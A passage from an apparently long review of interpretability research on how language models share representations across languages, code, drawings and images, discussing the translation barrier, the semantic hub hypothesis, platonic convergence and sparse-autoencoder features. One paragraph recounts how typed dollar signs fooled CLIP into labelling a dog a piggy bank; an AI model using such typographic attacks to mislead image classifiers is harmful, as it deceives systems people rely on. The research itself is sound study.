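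Finally, the late features that promote words in the weaker language can have too little effect on the output. Harrasse and colleagues inferred this by fine-tuning a model separately on Arabic, Chinese and German. They updated the CLT to match each new model and compared every feature's direction vector before and after. Most of the features whose vectors had turned by more than 60 degrees were in the last layers, where they now raised the probability of words in the fine-tuning language. Their vectors had also grown longer, so the same activation had a stronger effect. The early layers became better at assembling words in Arabic and German but worse in Chinese. The researchers tentatively attribute the decline in Chinese to more reliance on memorized patterns.

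The reasoning is that the features that change most are those the model had struggled with. But training on German text would probably strengthen features for German words even in a model that already wrote German well. Fine-tuning the same model on more English would provide a baseline. If the English features in the late layers changed just as much, the changes would be weak evidence of what had been wrong in the other languages.

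### The step from concept to word

Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* that a model often finds the right concept but fails to express it in the requested language. To estimate how many errors arise only in that last step, they asked Aya 23 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages (108 language pairs).

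They read the layers before the output with the logit lens and counted a word as solved if any of them gave a correct translation in any language other than the source. English accounted for only 31% of these correct intermediate words in Aya and 49% in Llama. For each word, let $s$ be 1 if the model solved it at an intermediate layer and $c$ be 1 if the final answer was correct, and otherwise 0. The share of failures due to the last step is then

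$$\text{TLP} = \frac{\sum (s - c)}{\text{number of wrong final answers}} .$$

If a model solves 280 of the 400 words at an intermediate layer but gets only 100 right at the end, 180 of its 300 errors arise in the last step, and the share is 60%. These are the averages over all target languages:

| Source language | Aya: solved at an intermediate layer | Aya: failures due to the last step | Llama: failures due to the last step |
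|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 84.6% | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| Hindi | 76.1% | 59.6% | 58.2% |
| Telugu | 25.3% | 17.5% | 52.1% |

The last step caused more than half of the failures in 65% of language pairs for Aya and 78% for Llama. For Spanish into Marathi, the share reached 91% in Llama. With Telugu, however, Aya mostly failed earlier, when mapping the source word to a concept. A weak language can therefore cause failures in processing the input or in producing the output. Translating Telugu input into a stronger language first would help Aya, while Marathi requires better output in the language itself.

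Bafna and colleagues' measure probably overstates the role of the last step. The final answer has to be correct in one particular language, but an intermediate answer can be correct in any of dozens of languages and at any of many layers. "Casa" means "house" in Spanish, Portuguese and Italian, so a layer that merely copied the Spanish input would apparently count as having solved the task. This may partly explain why Spanish has the highest figures. Requiring the same concept to appear in several languages or layers would reduce such false matches.

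The first step also depends somewhat on the output language. With Spanish as the source, the share of words Aya solved at intermediate layers was 33 percentage points lower when the target was Amharic than when it was English. Even a perfect last step would therefore leave part of the gap between Amharic and English.

Bafna and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B on four language pairs. The 70B model solved about as many words at intermediate layers as the 8B model but got more of them right in its final output. On this small sample, the larger model was mainly better at expressing concepts, although failures to express them still made up a large share of its errors. The experiments cover only single words, where one can list the correct answers in advance. For a summary or an open question, it would be much harder to tell whether an intermediate layer had already found the right content.

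## The semantic hub hypothesis and its tests

If a model represents a concept before it chooses a word, it could represent the same concept when given a line of code or a photograph. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that a model places every type of input it can process in one common vector space, arranged by meaning. They contrast this with a model that keeps each type of input in its own part of the space.

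### Two claims about one space

The first claim is about closeness. Let $w$ and $w'$ be two inputs of different types with the same meaning, such as an English sentence and its Chinese translation, and let $u$ be an unrelated input of the same type as $w'$. If $h$ is the residual vector at a given layer, the hypothesis predicts that

$$\text{sim}\big(h(w),\, h(w')\big) > \text{sim}\big(h(w),\, h(u)\big).$$

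Wu and colleagues use cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They compare two similarities because a single value is hard to interpret in a space with thousands of dimensions.

The second claim applies when one type of data dominated training. Words from that data should then "anchor" the space, so that the logit lens gives them higher probabilities whatever the input. If an English-dominated model is given the Chinese for "This paper is so hard to", the lens should give "write" a higher probability than its Chinese equivalent.

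The inequality is easy to satisfy. Suppose each vector has four coordinates, for English, Chinese, flowers and boats. Let "flower" be $(9, 0, 1, 0)$, and let the Chinese words for "flower" and "boat" be $(0, 9, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 9, 0, 1)$. The cosine is 0.012 for the matching pair and 0 for the other. The prediction holds, but almost 99% of each vector's squared length comes from its language coordinate. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the size of the gap and on how hard $u$ is to tell apart from $w'$. Real models also keep a clear trace of the input type. In models that accept several types, *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026) found that a classifier could identify the type almost perfectly from the vector at the answer position.

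### The brain model behind the name

Wu and colleagues borrow the term from the hub-and-spoke model of human semantic memory, which Patterson and colleagues set out in 2007. *Neurocognitive insights on conceptual knowledge and its breakdown* illustrates the model with the concept of an elephant. Separate brain regions, the spokes, encode the animal's shape, colour, smell, movement and name. A hub in the anterior (front) temporal lobes combines this information, and the concept arises from the hub and the relevant spokes together.

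The main evidence comes from semantic dementia. According to *A structural connectivity convergence zone in the ventral and anterior temporal lobes*, patients with this disease have shrinkage centred on the hub region and lose conceptual knowledge in every modality. Brain imaging offers a parallel to the translation tests. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) describes a study of Dutch–English bilinguals in which a classifier used activity in the left anterior temporal lobe to recognize spoken animal names across the two languages.

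Neuroscientists still disagree about the semantic hub. *Naming and conceptual understanding in frontotemporal dementia* notes that some favour a distributed system without a hub, and that others attribute generalization across concepts to the influence of language. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 33 patients in which the left anterior temporal lobe selectively supported abstract verbal meaning, while a neighbouring region contributed to both verbal and non-verbal meaning.

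The analogy between the brain's hub and a transformer's middle layers is loose. The brain's hub has two-way connections to separate sensory regions, whereas every input to a transformer passes through the middle layers in one direction, and the same residual stream carries both shared and input-specific information. The hub also combines several kinds of information about one object, while Wu and colleagues mostly gave their models one type of input at a time and compared the results. The brain model gives no language a special role, so it does not support the claim that the shared representations are anchored in a dominant language.

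### Six types of input

Wu and colleagues tested models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. For text, they used the last token's vector to represent the whole input.

| Input | Models | Matching input | Baseline | Words sought with the logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese sentences | Llama 2, Llama 3, Baichuan 2, BLOOM | English translation | Other sentences | Translation of the next word |
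| Sums such as "5+3" | Llama 3 | The sum in English words | Other sums | The next number in English |
| Python code | Llama 2 | None | None | "and" in lists; names of arguments |
| Logical structures | Llama 2, Llama 3, BLOOM | Sentence with that structure | Other pairs; names swapped | "agent", "recipient", "theme" |
| Images | LLaVA, Chameleon | Caption | Other captions | Colours, caption nouns, object labels |
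| Sounds | SALMONN | Text label | Other labels | Words of the label |

Matching inputs were generally more similar than the baseline, and for languages the gap was largest in the middle layers.

The language tests also add evidence that the debate over English lacked. When Llama 3 processed Chinese text, the lens favoured the English translation of the next word from about layer 17 to layer 31 of 32 (53 to 97% of the depth). In Baichuan 2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, English text produced Chinese tokens in the intermediate layers. BLOOM, whose training was more balanced, had no clear intermediate language, and its nearest tokens were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning. Its representations of translations were still closer together than those of unrelated sentences. The language that the lens shows therefore seems to follow the training mixture, and a model can bring translations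 together even when the lens shows no clear language.

For arithmetic, "5+3" was most similar to "five plus three", possibly because digits and number words have similar embeddings. But it was also more similar to "two plus six" than to sums with a different value. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the vectors represent the value, but the similarity could also come from the individual numbers. The second number in each sum had only one digit, so two additions with the same total must have first numbers within eight of each other. Comparing "50+3" with "forty-nine plus four" and "forty-nine plus five" would help to distinguish these explanations. The lens result was also weaker than the hypothesis predicts, since the English number word was only about as likely as the digit until layer 25, rather than more likely.

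Code and its English description rarely match closely enough for the similarity test, so Wu and colleagues used only the lens. At the commas in Python lists, the lens scored "and" higher than "or" and "not" in Llama 2's middle layers, as if the list were an English sentence. "And" is more common than either word, which could affect the scores, so commas with other functions would make a better baseline. Before an argument in a function call, the lens output was closer to the argument's name than to the expression in the program. In a call such as `area(3, 5)`, for example, the names might be "width" and "height". But the model may have seen these names in the function's definition, either in the program or in training, so the result could reflect knowledge of the code rather than processing through English.

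The test on logical structures has the strictest baseline. The structure of "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" lists Eleanor as the agent, Evelyn as the recipient and the cake as the theme. Swapping the two names in the structure keeps the same words but makes the meaning wrong. Across 2,233 such sentences, the correct structure was more similar to the sentence than the swapped one was, even after the researchers shuffled the order of its parts. BLOOM did little better than chance. The lens results were less clear. Llama 3 almost always ranked "agent" highest, and the right role came first only after the researchers subtracted each role's average probability. They found no such pattern in Llama 2.

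For images, the researchers compared 1,000 photographs with their captions. They also showed LLaVA plain coloured squares. The word closest to a patch's representation, out of the whole vocabulary, was the right colour for just over 20% of patches at best. In photographs, LLaVA's patches matched the label of the object they showed much better than a random label. Chameleon's patches matched the correct label better in only one middle layer, and the difference was not significant. For sounds, the logit lens gave the words of a clip's own label, such as "duck quacking", a higher probability than those of another label.

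### Steering through English

To find out whether the models use this space, Wu and colleagues intervened with English words while a model processed something else. In most cases, they added the difference between two word vectors to the residual stream,

$$h^{\ell} \leftarrow h^{\ell} + \alpha\,(v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}}),$$

and varied the strength $\alpha$. For Spanish and Chinese text, the difference between "Good" and "Bad" changed the sentiment of the continuation about as effectively as the equivalent words in the text's own language. They took these vectors from a middle layer, because the output vectors for "good" and "bad" may already be parallel to those for "bueno" and "malo".

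The most persuasive results come from experiments where the answer differs from the inserted word. Python's `range` function can take either just an end or both a start and an end. Adding the vector for "start" minus the vector for "end" at the opening bracket made Llama 2 write the two-argument version in up to 67% of 159 cases, although neither English word belongs in the output. In another experiment, SALMONN classified animals as mammals or non-mammals from their sounds. Inserting the name of a different animal at layer 13 shifted the answer towards the correct one for that animal, so the later layers must have used the English name to infer whether the animal was a mammal.

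In arithmetic expressions such as "4=1+3", changing "three" to "two" at the plus sign made the model write "4=1+2+1" in more than 90% of cases at the best intervention strength. Wu and colleagues conclude that the change affected the model's reasoning, but the result is weaker evidence than it looks. Once the model has written "4=1+2", it can add the missing "+1" from that text alone. The intervention also came late, at layer 25 in Llama 3 and layer 30 in Llama 2, where it may do little more than change the next token. Typing "4=1+2" into the prompt and counting how often the model adds "+1" would provide a baseline.

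In the image test, Chameleon was given image input with two colours. The researchers replaced the vectors for one colour with the output vector for a third colour's name minus the output vector for the original colour's name. At the best layer, the model then named the new colour and the unchanged one in over 80% of 48 cases. This rules out a general bias towards the inserted word. It does not show that the patches normally contain anything like an English word, because the model might process a colour word inserted at an image position as text.

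The interventions show that English directions can influence how a model handles other inputs, which closeness alone cannot show. They do not show whether the model depends on those directions. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) objects that Wu and colleagues only added signals and never switched anything off. Wu and colleagues also did not try to steer English text with Chinese words, and the meaning swaps in Haiku and Sonnet did not test this either.

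### Close vectors without shared features

The same paper points out that cosine similarity applies to whole vectors and not to individual units. The difference becomes clear when a dictionary rewrites both vectors as sums of features. Leaving out constants and reconstruction errors, their inner product is

$$x \cdot y = \sum_i f_i(x)\, f_i(y)\, \lVert d_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i(x)\, f_j(y)\; d_i \cdot d_j .$$

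The first sum comes from features active in both inputs. The second comes from different features whose directions happen to be aligned. Suppose English "small" activates one feature, Chinese "小" activates another, and the cosine between the two features' directions is 0.6. The two vectors then have a similarity of 0.6 but no feature in common. Conversely, the two words for "flower" in the example with flowers and boats share a feature, but their similarity is only 0.012.

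A dictionary can identify the features that two inputs share, so researchers can swap only those features, as with "small" and "hot" in Haiku. Wu and colleagues report no comparable experiment for images or sound. An overlap score misses a concept that the dictionary has split into separate features for different languages, but cosine similarity can still show that the two versions are close. Agreement between the two methods is therefore better evidence than either alone.

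### Which layers predict a translation or a caption

Cosine similarity works only within one model, because the coordinates of separately trained models have no fixed relation. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, avoid this by comparing neighbours. For each item $i$, they find its nearest neighbour $j^*(i)$ in space $X$ and look up how that neighbour ranks by distance from $i$ in space $Y$. The average over all $N$ items gives the information imbalance,

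$$\Delta(X \to Y) = \frac{2}{N-1}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} r^{Y}_{i,\,j^*(i)} .$$

The measure is close to 0 if $X$ predicts $Y$ well and about 1 if the two are unrelated. With 1,001 items, a value of 0.10 means an item's nearest neighbour in $X$ ranks about 50th out of 1,000 in $Y$. Unlike CKA or an overlap score, the measure can have different values for predicting $Y$ from $X$ and $X$ from $Y$.

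They first applied it to DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, using sentences from novels in English and six other European languages. In all six pairs, the central layers best predicted the translation. When they shuffled the translations, the imbalance was about 1 at every layer. Averages over the last 20 tokens gave better predictions than the last token alone, so Wu and colleagues, who used the last token, may have underestimated how close translations are.

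Around the middle of the model, English predicted Italian as well as Italian predicted English. In the last quarter, English was the better predictor. This is consistent with a language-neutral middle stage followed by an output stage biased towards English, as in Haiku. But the symmetry in the middle does not prove neutrality, because English and Italian would also predict each other equally well if both were represented in an English-like form.

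Larger models matched English and Italian better. Among Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the imbalance between the two languages fell with size, mostly in the inner layers, and was lower still in DeepSeek-V3. The layer with the best match also came slightly earlier in larger models. Hungarian, which has the least online text of the six languages, was the hardest to match with English, so the amount of training text probably matters too.

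For images, Acevedo and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3's vectors for captions, taken at about 60% of its depth, with two vision models that had learned without text:

| Vision model | Training task | Best layer | Captions predict images | Images predict captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-large | Match altered copies of the same image | Last | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| image-gpt-large | Predict the next pixel | About 40% of depth | 0.40 | 0.60 |

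These results suggest why meaning peaks in the middle of language models. A network that predicts the next piece of its input has to convert its representations back into words or pixels at the end, and image-gpt-large follows the same pattern as a language model. DINOv2 doesn't have to do this, and its last layer matches captions best. The size of the vision model had a limited effect. The imbalance fell from 0.15 in the small version of DINOv2 to 0.10 in the base version, and the large version did not reduce it further.

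Studies with other measures also point to the middle layers. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) found that English sentences and their translations into Italian, Dutch, Japanese and Korean share more neighbours in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B than in other layers. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) compared two sizes of Gemma 2 and found that their middle layers matched each other best.

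### How far separate models agree

The match between DeepSeek-V3 and DINOv2 fits the platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as models improve, their representations converge on a common statistical model of reality, whether the models learned from text, images or other data. Huh and colleagues drew their evidence mainly from 1,024 image-caption pairs. For each pair, they listed the image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and the caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, and counted how many pairs appeared in both lists.

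Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that part of the apparent trend comes from the size of the models. For CKA, the score expected by chance grows with the ratio of vector length to the number of items, so wider models look more alike even when they have nothing in common. Deeper models also give researchers more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times, repeated the whole analysis including the choice of layers, and rescaled the real score $s$ against the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed:

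$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right).$$

The correction reduces a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 to 0.14. It also lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models' representations converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them. They say this refines the platonic hypothesis without refuting it.

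*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a higher CKA score between language models with random weights (0.864) than between trained ones (0.612). A raw CKA score between two languages is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, dispute the part of the claim that survived. In a collection of 1,024 images, an image's ten nearest neighbours may be only loosely related to it, because the collection contains nothing closer. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the share of common neighbours between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger collection, a vision model might match a car with others in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with captions about the same make. Agreement remained stable when they instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection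 as neighbours. They conclude that text and images share broad categories but not the finer structure within them. More detailed captions increased agreement only up to 100 to 250 words, and recent language models did not continue the earlier trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

One defence of convergence is that counting shared neighbours gives no credit for near misses. Acevedo and colleagues point out that an item in eleventh place counts as a complete failure, however close it is. But Koepke and colleagues applied the same rule to pairs of language models and pairs of vision models, which still shared 35 to 62% of their neighbours in the large collections, so the rule alone cannot explain why the overlap between text and images collapses.

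Other replies question what the scores can show. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that neighbour counts and global scores differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so different results from the two do not establish that convergence is only local. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes describing what two models share by all the criteria they meet. *Reality and Practice* accepts that models converge but denies that this supports a platonic view of reality, because the measures only compare relations between inputs.

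Most of this dispute is about separately trained models, whereas Wu and colleagues studied single models that process several types of input. They also subtracted the similarity of mismatched pairs at each layer, which removes the effect of vector length. The objection about coarseness still applies to their results. A random caption usually describes a different subject, so a model could pass the image test by sharing only broad concepts such as "dog" and "kitchen" between images and text. Comparing a photograph of one dog with the caption for another would be a harder test, like swapping Eleanor and Evelyn in the logical structures. Wu and colleagues did not run such a test for photographs or sounds.

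## Features that respond to prose, drawing code and photographs

Wu and colleagues compared whole vectors for photographs and captions. A stricter approach is to look for a single unit that responds to both a picture of something and its name. The best-known early examples were neurons that researchers found before they had feature dictionaries for large models.

### A neuron for Spider-Man

In 2005, neuroscientists described neurons in the human brain that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes similar neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model with an image network and a text network trained together to match pictures with their captions. One neuron near the end of the image network responded to photographs of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him and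 pictures of the word "spider". A person-detecting neuron in Inception v1, an older image classifier, responded to photographs of faces but barely to drawings or text.

Goh and colleagues studied only CLIP's image network, so the "text" was always writing inside a picture. The neuron responds to three kinds of image, but this doesn't show that CLIP represents a photograph and a typed sentence in the same way.

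The neurons also respond to related things. The researchers labelled about 650 images that activated a Donald Trump neuron to different degrees. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Photographs of associates such as Mike Pence also activated the neuron, but more weakly.

CLIP's answers depend on these neurons, so writing can fool the model. OpenAI describes a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". By activating it with dollar signs, the researchers made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

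CLIP could often recognize that a photograph came from San Francisco, but OpenAI's researchers found no San Francisco neuron. They suggested that the information might be encoded as a direction in the model's activations that didn't match any single neuron. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for such directions.

### A text dictionary applied to photographs

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported a Golden Gate Bridge feature from the largest of their three dictionaries for the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. To test it across languages, they took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. In every example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary.

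For photographs, the researchers excluded features that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift, because some features fire strongly on many images whatever they show. Among the remaining features, the bridge feature responded most strongly to a picture of the bridge. The next strongest were two features for places and phone numbers in San Francisco, and one for landmarks and nature trails. About 12 million features in this dictionary were in use, so the bridge feature is very unlikely to have ranked first by chance.

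Sonnet accepts images, so an SAE trained on both images and text could have created the link itself. Even if Sonnet used separate directions for text about the bridge and pictures of it, an SAE might learn one feature whose encoder responded to either if the two often appeared together in its training data. The text-only SAE could not have learned the link this way because its training data contained no images. If its bridge feature fires on a photograph, Sonnet must have given the photograph's vector a component that the feature's encoder had learned to detect in text.

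That component may be only part of how the model represents the bridge in the photograph. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) describes joint image-text embeddings in which a concept has the same strength in both inputs but may have different directions. Leaving out noise and constants, one can write this as

$$x_{\text{image}} = \sum_i z_i\, \phi_i, \qquad x_{\text{text}} = \sum_i z_i\, \psi_i .$$

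Here $z_i$ is the strength of concept $i$, and $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$ are its directions for images and text. As an invented example, suppose both directions for "bridge" have length 1, the cosine between them is 0.5, and the strength is 8. A text feature with encoder vector $\psi$ and a constant of −0.5 then has a value of 7.5 on the text and 3.5 on the photograph. It fires on both, although only a quarter of the squared length of the photograph's bridge vector lies along the text direction. Later layers could use the other three quarters when the model describes the photograph.

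Researchers could settle this by suppressing the bridge feature while Sonnet processes the photograph and checking whether it still names the bridge. The best-known steering result for this feature comes from a text conversation, in which Sonnet identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when researchers set the feature to ten times its maximum activation.

The photographs are also weaker evidence than the text of how reliably the feature responds. For text, Claude 3 Opus rated how well roughly 1,000 of the feature's activations matched its label, and the strong activations received high ratings. The researchers chose the example images by hand, mainly from Wikimedia Commons, so the images show that the feature can respond to photographs, but not how often it fails to respond to the bridge or responds to something else.

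Some of the matches are more abstract. A feature for security flaws in code also fires on pictures of people getting past security measures, and a feature for software backdoors fires on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. These pictures have little in common with code except the idea of a hidden or insecure way in.

Features for ordinary code are less general. Features for Python syntax partly carried over to Java but not to more distant languages such as Haskell. Templeton and colleagues had found only one clear example of a feature shared by very different programming languages. It fires on errors in Python, C and Scheme, including the misspelled variable "rihgt", but not on the same misspelling in English prose.

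Chen, Gallifant and colleagues obtained a similar result with photographs in an open model. They applied SAEs trained on the text model Gemma 2B to a version of LLaVA built on Gemma, and got the clearest results in the middle layers. Of 100 pictures of dolphins, 88 shared a feature labeled as underwater animals and marine research. Of 100 pictures of clouds, 89 shared a feature labeled as cloud computing. Computing does not look like a cloud, so the second match probably depends on the English word, as one would expect if English words anchor the shared space. The labels were generated automatically, and the researchers describe the work as in progress.

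### Eyes drawn with characters and code

A model that receives only text can still be given pictures written as text. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) studied two kinds in *Visual Features Across Modalities*. ASCII art arranges ordinary characters into a picture, for example with two @ signs as eyes. SVG is a code format that lists the positions, sizes and colours of shapes that a web browser draws.

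Researchers asked Claude to draw smiley faces in ASCII and SVG, then removed all comments and descriptions. They gave the drawings to Claude 3.5 Haiku and examined its activity with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a middle layer. One feature was active on the eyes in the ASCII face, the circles for the eyes in the SVG code, and prose about eyes in several languages.

The feature depends on the surrounding drawing. An @ sign alone does not activate it, but two @ signs together with a single underscore and slashes for the forehead do. In SVG, the circle for the face has to come before the circles for the eyes. The response also changed with the number of characters in each ASCII line, the colour of the SVG circles, and the width and height of the drawing. Tarng and colleagues also say that these features are robust to changes in colour and radius, but they give no measurements, so the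 size of the colour effect is unclear.

The researchers found similar features in models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the base version of Sonnet 4.5, the same features for eyes, mouth and nose responded to the ASCII face and to an SVG drawing of a dog. Several features often responded to the same stretch of code, but each responded most strongly to the code for its own facial part. Since similar features appeared in several models, the result is unlikely to be peculiar to Haiku. The researchers did not compare the models on the same measure, so the result does not show whether sharing increases with capability.

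### What happens when the code is reordered

At each token, these models can use only the text before it. The order of the shapes therefore affects the features, even when it makes no difference to the finished picture:

| Drawing | Change to the code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Smiley face, ASCII and SVG | Eyes moved above the rest of the face | The eyes feature no longer fires on them |
| Dog drawn by Claude | One eye moved above the torso | The response to that eye falls; the other eye and the pupils still activate the feature |
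| Dog drawn by Claude | Mouth and tail curves moved away from the eyes | The mouth feature responds most to the red collar |
| Dog drawn by a person | Nose moved from before the eyes to after them | A nose feature appears |

The nose is the most informative case because its feature appears in only one version of the code, even though both versions produce the same image if the nose and eyes don't overlap. At that point in the code, the feature reflects what the model can infer from the shapes so far, not what a viewer would see. The model might still represent the whole drawing later, which researchers could check by comparing the features active at the last token of each version.

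Some activations were mistaken, such as when the ears and nose in the dog drawing also activated the eyes feature. Once the code has drawn an animal's torso, the model seems to treat the next shapes as possible body parts. Tarng and colleagues compare this to pareidolia, the human tendency to see faces in clouds.

When the code was in its original order, the feature for mouths and lips was most active on the curve for the left side of the dog's muzzle. It was also weakly active at the start of the tail's code, but stopped as soon as the curve's coordinates began. After the researchers moved these curves, the feature was active throughout the code for the collar, a rounded red rectangle, and into the code for the bell.

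The collar is a red rounded rectangle, which could easily be a mouth in another drawing, so the feature may be responding to its shape and colour. It may also be responding to the collar's position in the code, if a mouth usually follows the eyes. Tarng and colleagues leave this open. Changing the collar to a green square without moving it in the code would help distinguish between the two explanations.

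### Turning a smile into a frown

A feature that detects a smile in code might play no part in drawing one. Tarng and colleagues tested this by giving the Sonnet 4.5 base model the code for a simple SVG face and asking for another in a similar style. The face consists of a yellow circle, two small black circles and a curve. The curve runs from (30, 60) to (70, 60) and bends towards a third point at (50, 80). Vertical coordinates in SVG increase downwards, and the middle of the curve is at

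$$y = \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 60 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 80 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 60 = 70 .$$

The middle of the mouth is ten units below its corners, so the face smiles. Changing the 80 to 60 would make the mouth straight, and changing it to 40 would turn it into a frown. Changing one number can therefore change the emotion the face shows, even though the code contains no word for that emotion.

Without steering, the model copied the SVG face with the smile slightly lower. The researchers then steered with features they had found using plain sentences about smiles, eyes and cats. Subtracting a "say smile" feature, which promotes the word "smile", produced a frown, or a straight mouth at an intermediate strength. Steering with the same feature also turned the ASCII face's smile into a frown. Adding a "say cat" feature gave the SVG face ears, whiskers and a muzzle, and adding a "say wrinkles" feature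 gave it wrinkles. The drawings otherwise kept the original's bold colours and round shapes.

The researchers had found the features in prose, but steering with them changed the geometry of a drawing in a matching way. This is stronger evidence for a common representation than activity alone. The effect must involve more than raising or lowering the score for one word, since drawing a frown requires different coordinates and drawing a cat requires new shapes. Tarng and colleagues do not report using features first identified in drawings to change prose.

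Features that promote a word worked better for steering than features that detect the concept in the input, though the researchers give no success rates for either group. This may be because a detecting feature mainly represents what the existing code depicts, while a promoting feature affects what the model writes next.

A feature can, however, promote the right word without affecting whether the model says it. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) show this in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* with two features for "green". Both promote words for green, and both are active on the same token when the model has to name the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The ineffective feature connects mainly to later features for hex codes, the notation that web pages use for colours. When the researchers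 asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

The model therefore uses partly different features to write green as a word and as a colour code. An overlap score could miss this difference because both features are active on the prose question.

Goel and colleagues then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, with only one feature in each group that changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored the rank $r$ of the correct one among $n$ as $(r-1)/(n-1)$, where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5. Given the texts that activated each feature most and the words it promoted, Opus scored 0.446 on average. Adding the later features that each one connects to improved the average to 0.355. With five candidates, this would move the correct feature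 from an average rank of about 2.8 to 2.4. The usual descriptions of a feature are evidently a poor guide to what it does, which is a reason to test a feature labelled "eyes" by intervention.

### Drawings that are still text

Tarng and colleagues present selected examples and do not count how common such features are. A model could share a few features for eyes and mouths between drawings and prose but still represent most of a drawing separately. To check this, they could calculate an overlap score between a drawing and a description of it, with unrelated drawings as a baseline, much as Lindsey and colleagues did for translations. Their examples are mainly concrete objects, and they leave open whether features for artistic style work the same way.

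The study did not investigate how the features become active. The model might compare coordinates to determine that two small circles lie inside a larger one, or it might have learned that small circles often follow a large one in code for a face. Changing only the coordinates of the small circles to move them outside the face would distinguish these explanations. If the eyes feature stayed active, the order of the code would matter more than the layout of the drawing.

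The model could have learned the second pattern from its training text. *ASCIIBench* (2025) notes that ASCII art is already in the training data of language models and suits how they divide text into tokens. SVG code on the web can also contain comments or names such as "left-eye". Removing these labels from the test drawings does not undo what the model learned from labelled drawings in training. It could connect circles with eyes the way it connects "petit" with smallness, from the surrounding words. The shared feature would then be more like one that links two languages than one that links language and vision.

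Models are also inconsistent at recognizing these drawings. In *ASCIIEval*, a test of how well models identify ASCII art, commercial models exceeded 70% accuracy only in certain categories, and accuracy varied with the length of the drawing. No model did better when it received the same drawing as both text and an image. Having both might help if they provided independent evidence for a shared feature, but it would not help a model that made the same mistakes with each.

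A stricter test of the eyes feature would use photographs of eyes, which reach a model as patches of pixels instead of tokens of text.

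## Where images and speech meet text features inside multimodal models

A photograph usually reaches a language model through a second network. Gemma 3 4B scales each image to 896 × 896 pixels and cuts it into 4,096 square patches. SigLIP, an encoder that learned to match images with captions, turns the patches into vectors, and pooling reduces these to 256. An adapter, often a single matrix, converts each pooled vector $v_i$ to the length of a word embedding. The language model then reads the results together with the embeddings $t_j$ of the prompt:

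$$e_i = W v_i + b, \qquad \text{input} = (e_1, \dots, e_{256},\ t_1, \dots, t_n).$$

From here on, image and text positions pass through the same layers, so researchers can look for the same features at both.

A feature shared between images and text is a stronger finding than one shared within a text-only model. In text, different languages can share names, digits and word fragments, and even code that draws an eye can appear near the word "eye". A patch of a photograph has no token in common with any word, so shared spelling cannot explain why a feature responds to both a picture of a bridge and the word "bridge". The image encoder is also often trained separately from the language model.

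However, this link depends on training. CLIP and SigLIP learned from captioned images, and adapter training adjusts the adapter to output vectors that help the language model produce the correct text. The link also depends on whether the language model's weights change during adapter training.

### Text features applied to image vectors

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) connected CLIP's image encoder to Gemma 2 2B, froze both, and trained only a linear adapter on about 1.3 million examples. Google had trained its public SAEs for Gemma on text alone. Because Gemma itself did not change, any SAE feature that fires on an image is one the model already used for text.

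At each layer, the researchers measured how accurately the SAE reconstructed the image vectors and how many features it needed. They also took the three most active features for each image, excluding those that fire on many images or texts, and asked GPT-4o whether any of their labels strongly matched something in the picture. All three measures converged at around layer 18 of 26 (69% of the depth). In earlier layers, the SAEs reconstructed the image vectors poorly and used many more features, and the labels matched less often.

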